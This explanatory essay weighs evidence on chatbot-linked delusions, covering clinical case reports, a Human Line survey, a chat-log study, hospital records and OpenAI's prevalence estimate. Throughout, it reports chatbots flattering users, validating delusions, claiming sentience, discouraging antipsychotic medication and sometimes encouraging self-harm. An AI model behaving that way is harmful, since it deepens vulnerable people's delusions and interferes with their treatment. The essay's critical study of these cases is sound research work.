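Doctors' reports cover fewer people but give much more detail about what else was going on in their lives. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes "Ms. A", a 26-year-old medical professional with depression, anxiety and ADHD who had never been psychotic or manic. She took an antidepressant and a prescription stimulant. After 36 hours without sleep, she began using GPT-4o and asked it whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. ChatGPT at first warned her that it could never replace him. As she kept pressing through another sleepless night, it told her that "digital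 resurrection tools" were emerging and that she wasn't crazy. Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that she could communicate with her brother.

She recovered on an antipsychotic and went home after a week. Then her outpatient psychiatrist stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the other two drugs, and she went back to ChatGPT. Three months later, after losing sleep on a trip, she became delusional again.

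Her relapse is weak evidence that the chatbot caused her psychosis, even though a relapse on renewed exposure is often a good clue to a cause. She was using ChatGPT again, but she was also back on the stimulant and the antidepressant, losing sleep, and no longer taking the antipsychotic. Her doctors had not ruled out bipolar disorder either. Pierre and colleagues add that her second set of delusions arose largely without ChatGPT's encouragement, which suggests that its role could have been coincidental. Yet they conclude from the logs that it "clearly played a facilitating or mediating role" in the first episode. That seems fair, although ChatGPT could have helped to form a particular delusion without causing the psychosis.

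Keith Sakata, who works at the same university, has published much less about his dozen patients, one of whom may be Ms. A. Harrison Dupré reported in *Research Psychiatrist Warns He’s Seeing a Wave of AI Psychosis* (2025) that Sakata wrote on social media that they had ended up in hospital after "losing touch with reality because of AI". He was more careful when he spoke to the news site Mashable, saying that AI may not cause psychosis but can "supercharge vulnerabilities", and that the patients he knew were isolated, according to the *Health Journalism Glossary* of AHCJ, an association of health journalists. Without the patients' histories and chat logs, his account shows little more than that a hospital psychiatrist was seeing such cases.

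Shah and Morrin describe a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history, and none known in his family, who took psilocybin mushrooms, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a recreational event. He then slept for about five hours over six nights and talked intensively to ChatGPT, which affirmed his "spiritual awakening" and told him he might be "a prototype for what's next". They consider the drugs the likelier cause of his crisis and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative. He got better while the ward restricted his access to ChatGPT, but he was also sleeping again, off the drugs and, at first, taking an antipsychotic.

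The chatbot's effect on his treatment is clearer. It discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic the emergency department had prescribed, and he cited its advice when he refused the drug.

*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a similar case in a 19-year-old. He already believed that online media were sending him coded messages, and doctors had diagnosed a first psychosis before they learned that he spent his evenings with a chatbot called "Noah". Noah validated his belief that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses. He improved over about three months after the team switched him to long-acting injections and helped him cut back on the chatbot. His lack of insight could also explain the missed doses, and the injections alone could explain much of the recovery. Still, this is probably the most persuasive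 example of a chatbot making an existing illness worse, because patients who stop taking antipsychotics often get worse.

A 13-year-old girl's case fits the idea that chatbots make mental illness start earlier. Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, reports that she had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot over three months, sometimes staying up for five hours at night, and that its replies suggested she had supernatural powers. She arrived at hospital with grandiose delusions and was hearing the voices of ancestors and politicians. But she had a family history of mood disorder and had been anxious and depressed before. She had also been drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks and probably had a viral illness. About two months later she became depressed, and doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder. She may well have developed it anyway, though perhaps later.

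The best case for the claim that chatbots cause these crises comes from Denmark. In August 2026, Østergaard and the patient's own psychiatrist described a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness and no drug use. About three months before his admission, he uploaded about 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT and asked for a psychological assessment. The answer impressed him, and he began writing to ChatGPT much more. His family noticed a change about a month later. He came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement and could predict the stock market to protect Europe from American tariffs, and ChatGPT kept confirming these beliefs. He spent two days wandering the grounds of parliament. Doctors eventually diagnosed a manic episode with psychosis. Seven months after leaving hospital, he had no symptoms and was working full-time.

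Several of the usual alternative explanations are weak in this case. The patient drank little, and his smartwatch showed that he generally slept about eight hours a night. His heavy use of ChatGPT also seems to have started before anyone noticed that he was ill. He is sure that he would not have fallen ill without it, and the two psychiatrists agree with him.

Østergaard and his co-author are too confident in their conclusion about ChatGPT's role. The man was finishing a master's thesis while a close relative was dying, both his parents had just learned that they were seriously ill, and an injured foot kept him from exercising. Mania can also begin in someone's twenties without any chatbot, and seven healthy months can't rule out bipolar disorder. Uploading 200 pages of a diary might have been an early symptom. Their conclusion depends on what would have happened without ChatGPT, which they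 concede they can't know.

The case also weakens one argument on the other side. Torous is somewhat reassured that patients don't arrive at hospital saying that AI caused their illness. This man mentioned ChatGPT in the emergency department, but nobody followed it up. The connection came to light only because he read a newspaper article about chatbots and delusions about six months after his discharge and contacted the journalist. Hospitals could be missing other cases in the same way.

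His clean history, like that of Brisson's relative, shows only that nobody had found a vulnerability. Pierre and colleagues list several that an ordinary history could miss, including undiagnosed mild mood disorders and a lifelong inclination towards mysticism. Relatives can carry a genetic risk without becoming ill, so a healthy family doesn't rule out a vulnerability either.

But an existing vulnerability doesn't rule out the chatbot as a cause, just as a peanut allergy doesn't rule out the peanut as the cause of a reaction. On the stress-vulnerability model, some predisposed people never become psychotic because they never meet enough stress. If a chatbot supplies the remaining stress, it has made someone ill who would otherwise have stayed well. Sarma thinks a chatbot is unlikely to trigger psychosis or mania in a person with no underlying vulnerability. He may be right, but the strong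 claim requires only that chatbots trigger these conditions in some vulnerable people who would not otherwise have developed them.

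## What have the data shown since researchers asked for more than anecdotes?

In 2025, when most of what was known came from newspapers, Østergaard asked for case reports by doctors. According to Aarhus University, he also wanted interviews with patients, and experiments that measure volunteers' thoughts, mood and brain activity while they talk to a chatbot. None of this would show how common the problem is, which requires counting cases in a known population. A review in Psychiatric Times (2025) found no systematic monitoring of harm from chatbots, and criticised technology companies for failing to "carefully surveil or transparently report adverse consequences".

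Doctors and patients can report a drug's suspected side effects to a regulator without having to prove that the drug caused them, and a cluster of similar reports, known as a signal, can prompt a proper study. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) propose a similar system for AI, in which companies would share anonymised records with independent researchers and health authorities, including records of worrying use that led to no reported harm. So far, researchers have had to work with the reports Brisson's group collects, hospital notes, and whatever companies choose to publish.

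### The Human Line survey

In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed answers people gave on the Human Line Project's website between August 2025 and February 2026. They screened 237 responses, 137 from people describing their own experience and 100 from relatives, partners and others. After removing duplicates, empty forms and answers with too little detail, they had 95 first-hand and 90 second-hand reports.

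Pairs of raters with clinical experience at King's College London read each report and coded every feature as present, possibly mentioned, not mentioned or explicitly absent. Morrin settled disagreements, and the published counts include only features whose final rating was "present".

Researchers found delusions in 102 of the 185 reports (55.1%). In those reports, 58 people had grandiose beliefs, 35 had persecutory ones and 47 believed the AI was conscious. In 50 of the 102, the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. Four relatives or friends reported a suicide.

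The figure of 102 is uncertain, and another pair of clinicians could reasonably have reached a somewhat different total. Before Morrin stepped in, the two raters agreed about delusions in 70.8% of reports. Their kappa was 0.52, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. This is moderate agreement, which is not surprising, since a short account written months later may not show how firmly someone held a belief or whether they ever tested it.

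Still, many reports fall outside the label "AI psychosis". Nearly half contained no definite delusion, even though the group is known for helping people with AI delusions. Only 39 people (21.1%) were hospitalized. These figures fit Harrison Dupré's broad description of the collection better than the Pulitzer Center's "psychiatric emergencies".

The raters found hallucinations in six reports (3.2%). This is only weak support for the objection that these cases mostly involve delusions without the other symptoms of psychosis, because the form for relatives and friends didn't ask about hallucinations. Reports included them only if someone thought to mention them. The form did list "Psychosis" and "Delusions" as separate types of harm, but respondents chose which boxes to tick, and no clinician had to agree.

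First-hand and second-hand reports also differ a good deal:

| Feature coded as present | First-hand (95) | Second-hand (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Delusions | 46 (48.4%) | 56 (62.2%) |
| Loss of insight | 21 (22.1%) | 54 (60.0%) |
| Isolation | 29 (30.5%) | 76 (84.4%) |
| Chatbot validated beliefs | 36 (37.9%) | 23 (25.6%) |
| Earlier psychiatric diagnosis | 52 (54.7%) | 8 (8.9%) |
| Suspected first mental illness of its kind | 30 (31.6%) | 53 (58.9%) |
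| Hospital admission | 19 (20.0%) | 20 (22.2%) |

Morrin and colleagues suggest that people who have lost insight may not recognise their own delusions, or that relatives tend to report worse cases. Both explanations are plausible, but the similar rates of hospital admission count somewhat against the second-hand cases being much more severe. Some of the gaps probably come from the questions themselves. The second-hand form asked directly whether the person had become isolated but not whether the chatbot had agreed with them, and a relative may never have seen the conversation.

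The difference in earlier diagnoses is the one most likely to mislead, because the second-hand form never asked about them, according to a footnote to the results. The 8.9% counts only cases where relatives volunteered a diagnosis, so it doesn't show that most of the people they described had no psychiatric history, like Brisson's own relative. The overall figure of 32.4% mixes those cases with answers from the people affected. The first-hand figure is the one to use, and it means that more than half of those people already had a psychiatric diagnosis, though only eight of the 95 had a psychotic disorder.

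For the same reason, the second-to-last row does not show that most second-hand cases were new illnesses. Raters had to judge this from accounts by people who had not been asked about earlier illness, and agreement between raters was low (kappa = 0.35).

These percentages do not apply to chatbot users in general, because the people who filled in the form had found the Human Line Project, believed that a chatbot had done harm and wanted to report it. Nobody knows how many others had similar experiences and did not report them, or how many used chatbots just as heavily without trouble. Morrin and colleagues therefore call their results "preliminary signal detection" and make no claim about prevalence or cause.

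Brisson, a co-author, is the Human Line Project's chief executive and declares no payment for that role. He helped prepare the data and edit the paper, while the King's researchers did the coding and analysis. His group received no fee. Morrin and Pollak declare research funding from OpenAI for other work. The paper therefore has ties both to a group that refers people to lawyers and to a company those lawyers are suing, which is awkward but probably better than ties to only one of them.

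### Nineteen people's chat logs

Unlike the survey, chat logs don't rely on people remembering what the chatbot wrote. Moore and colleagues collected logs from 19 people, apparently the same 19 whose messages Mehta and colleagues used to model how users and chatbots influence each other. If so, agreement between the two papers isn't independent confirmation.

The team advertised a survey for people who felt a chatbot had harmed them, and some sent in their logs. Others gave theirs to the Human Line Project, which had identifying details removed and passed the logs on with their consent. Journalists referred some participants too. The researchers left out logs that were not in English, were hard to process, or showed no sign of delusions.

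The remaining logs contained 391,562 messages, too many to read closely, so the team drew up 28 codes and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash apply them. On a sample of 560 messages, Gemini agreed with the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time. Agreement varied a lot between codes, and was barely above chance for the code about chatbots misrepresenting their abilities.

According to this coding, 15.5% of users' messages showed delusional thinking, and the chatbot presented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its messages. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed some form of sycophancy, but that broad category includes summarising what the user has just written to show understanding, which good therapists also do. More worryingly, chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5% of their messages.

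Moore and colleagues also looked at how chatbots responded in a crisis. Two of them checked every user message that Gemini had flagged and confirmed 69 about suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or assisted it in 9.9%. One participant died by suicide. There were also 82 messages about violence towards others. The paper gives the share that the chatbot encouraged as a third in some places and 17% in another, so neither figure deserves much weight until the discrepancy is explained.

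The 15.5% figure is a share of messages, not the share of people who become delusional. All 19 people had delusions because the researchers excluded logs without them. A sample selected this way can't be used to estimate how common such cases are, even if it contains many thousands of messages.

The selection also affects some of the more striking results, such as the finding that every participant treated the chatbot as sentient at some point. This doesn't establish that the belief is central to a spiral. Misconstruing the chatbot's sentience was one of the codes that counted as delusional, so the researchers were more likely to keep logs that contained it. The survey doesn't have this problem. In it, 46.1% of the people with delusions believed that the AI was conscious, so the belief is clearly common but probably not universal.

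The study also had no comparison group, so 70% of the messages that the same chatbots sent to contented users may have been sycophantic too. Moore and colleagues found that conversations went on for more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. Romance might keep people talking, or people already absorbed in a conversation might be more likely to turn romantic.

The logs do establish that chatbots wrote these things often, and to people in serious trouble. In the survey, raters found validation in only about half of the delusional cases. The logs suggest that this figure is too low, and that many people didn't mention the flattery or didn't recognise it.

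The Stanford team thanks Brisson and Allan Brooks for connecting it with participants. It also received computing credits from OpenAI and Google, and a gift from OpenAI.

### Hospital records

Hospitals can count cases against a known number of patients, which is not possible with the survey or the logs. Their clinicians also examined the people involved.

Østergaard's group searched notes written up to June 2025 on nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in the Central Denmark Region for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and likely misspellings. The terms appeared in the notes of 126 patients. Two assessors thought chatbot use might have worsened the condition of 38 of them. Delusions were the most common problem, affecting 11 patients, and others included suicidal thoughts, eating disorders and mania. Another 32 patients seemed to use chatbots constructively, for instance to understand their symptoms or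 feel less lonely.

Aarhus University's *New research* quotes Østergaard calling these cases "the tip of the iceberg". He is probably right that the search missed many, since nobody routinely asked patients about chatbots and the search could find only what was written down. But the records can't show how many it missed. Mentions of harmful use rose over time, though Østergaard attributes part of the rise to staff becoming more aware of the technology.

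Bergson and colleagues used a stricter definition in their Vanderbilt study, published in October 2026. They started with 215,712 people who had received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026, searched their notes for AI-related words, and kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. That left 73. They counted a patient as a case of AI psychosis only if the notes described chatbot use that made the psychosis worse. Twenty-eight patients met that definition, or 0.013% of the original group. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use, and 17 had used AI for ordinary things such as finding recipes.

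Seventeen of the 28 (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, the result that drew the most attention. This compares with 29% of patients who only had delusions about AI and 18% of the ordinary users. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, offers an explanation in Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). Early psychosis is confusing, she says, and people are "hungry for answers". If she is right, the illness often comes before the heavy chatbot use, even when the chatbot then makes it worse.

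The headline on that article goes further than the study does. First episodes made up 61% of AI psychosis cases, but that doesn't show that AI psychosis is more common among first-episode patients, because Bergson and colleagues don't report how many first-episode patients Vanderbilt treated in total. Among the 73 patients whose notes mentioned AI, those in a first episode were more likely to be cases (61%, against 24% of the others). But doctors may take a fuller history from someone who has just become psychotic, and so be more likely to hear about ChatGPT.

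Patients described as "first episode" can still have a psychiatric history. Of the 28 patients, 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital before, 24 had received outpatient treatment and 25 had taken psychiatric medication. This partly reflects where the researchers looked, because people who receive mental health care tend to have received it before. Still, it matches the first-hand survey reports, in which a psychiatric history was common and earlier psychosis was not. This pattern counts against the view that chatbots only worsen known psychotic illness, but it also gives little support to Brisson's suggestion that this could happen to anyone.

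The hospital data and the survey seem to point to different diagnoses, most likely because they covered different people. Hallucinations were rare in the survey, which would fit delusional disorder, but none of the 28 Vanderbilt patients had that diagnosis. Seven had schizophrenia, seven had bipolar disorder with psychotic features, and eight had unspecified psychosis. The Vanderbilt data included only patients whom doctors had already diagnosed with a psychotic disorder, while most people in the survey had no recorded contact with a health professional. Someone who believed in false mathematics for three weeks and then recovered at home might be in the survey but would not be in the hospital data.

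Vanderbilt's total is probably too low as well. *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization*, Becker's Behavioral Health's summary of a New York Times survey of more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists, mentions a Vanderbilt psychologist who saw seven patients in one year whose delusions escalated after long conversations with AI. It would be odd for one psychologist to see so many if the whole medical centre had only 28 in more than three years. The survey has its own problem, since clinicians with something dramatic to report were more likely to talk.

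All of these sources are compatible with the suspicion that GPT-4o, the model OpenAI released in May 2024, was especially harmful. Twenty-four of the 28 Vanderbilt cases came after its release. GPT-4o accounted for 81% of the Stanford chats, although the team couldn't identify the model for nine participants. In the survey, harm most often began between April and September 2025, around the time of the sycophantic update and a new feature that let ChatGPT remember earlier conversations.

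But ChatGPT was also gaining users throughout this period, and for a long time most of them got GPT-4o. The survey opened in August 2025, so people were most likely to report recent crises. Moore and colleagues still found sycophancy and delusional content in conversations with GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default, though they had too little data to tell whether GPT-5 was any better.

### OpenAI's estimate

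Only AI companies can see how all their users behave. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania, and that 0.01% of messages contain such signs. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) calculates that 0.07% of 800 million weekly users is about 560,000 people.

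That is a huge number, and unlike the Human Line survey, it has a denominator. It is much less clear what the number counts. OpenAI's system looks for signs in what users type, and no clinician interviews them. The company describes isolated delusions as a "less severe" signal than psychosis or mania, and doesn't explain whether the 0.07% includes people with delusions alone, who are at the centre of the argument over the name.

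False positives are a serious problem when measuring something this rare. Suppose 350 of every million users show real signs, and the system catches all of them. If it also wrongly flags one in every 2,900 of the rest, it will flag about 350 more. OpenAI would then report 0.07%, and half of the people counted would have been wrongly flagged. A novelist writing a paranoid character could easily be among them, and the Stanford team had to revise its instructions several times to separate role-play from sincere belief. The estimate could also be too low if the system misses people whose delusions sound reasonable. OpenAI acknowledges the problem of false positives and warns that its estimates may change materially.

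Even if the 0.07% figure is accurate, it doesn't show that ChatGPT harmed anyone, because some users would be psychotic or manic in any given week without it. To find out whether ChatGPT adds to their number, researchers would need the rate among similar people who don't use it, which OpenAI doesn't provide. They also can't convert the weekly figure into a yearly one without knowing how many people are counted in more than one week.

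Bergson and colleagues write that their 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's estimate, which is hard to accept because OpenAI's 0.07% is more than five times as high and measures something different. The Vanderbilt figure is the share of mental health patients, over more than three years, whose notes recorded a chatbot worsening their psychosis. OpenAI's is the share of all users who showed possible symptoms in one week, whether or not the chatbot contributed. The Danish study's 38 out of nearly 54,000 patients is also 0.07%, but that figure isn't comparable either, because the 38 include people with eating disorders.
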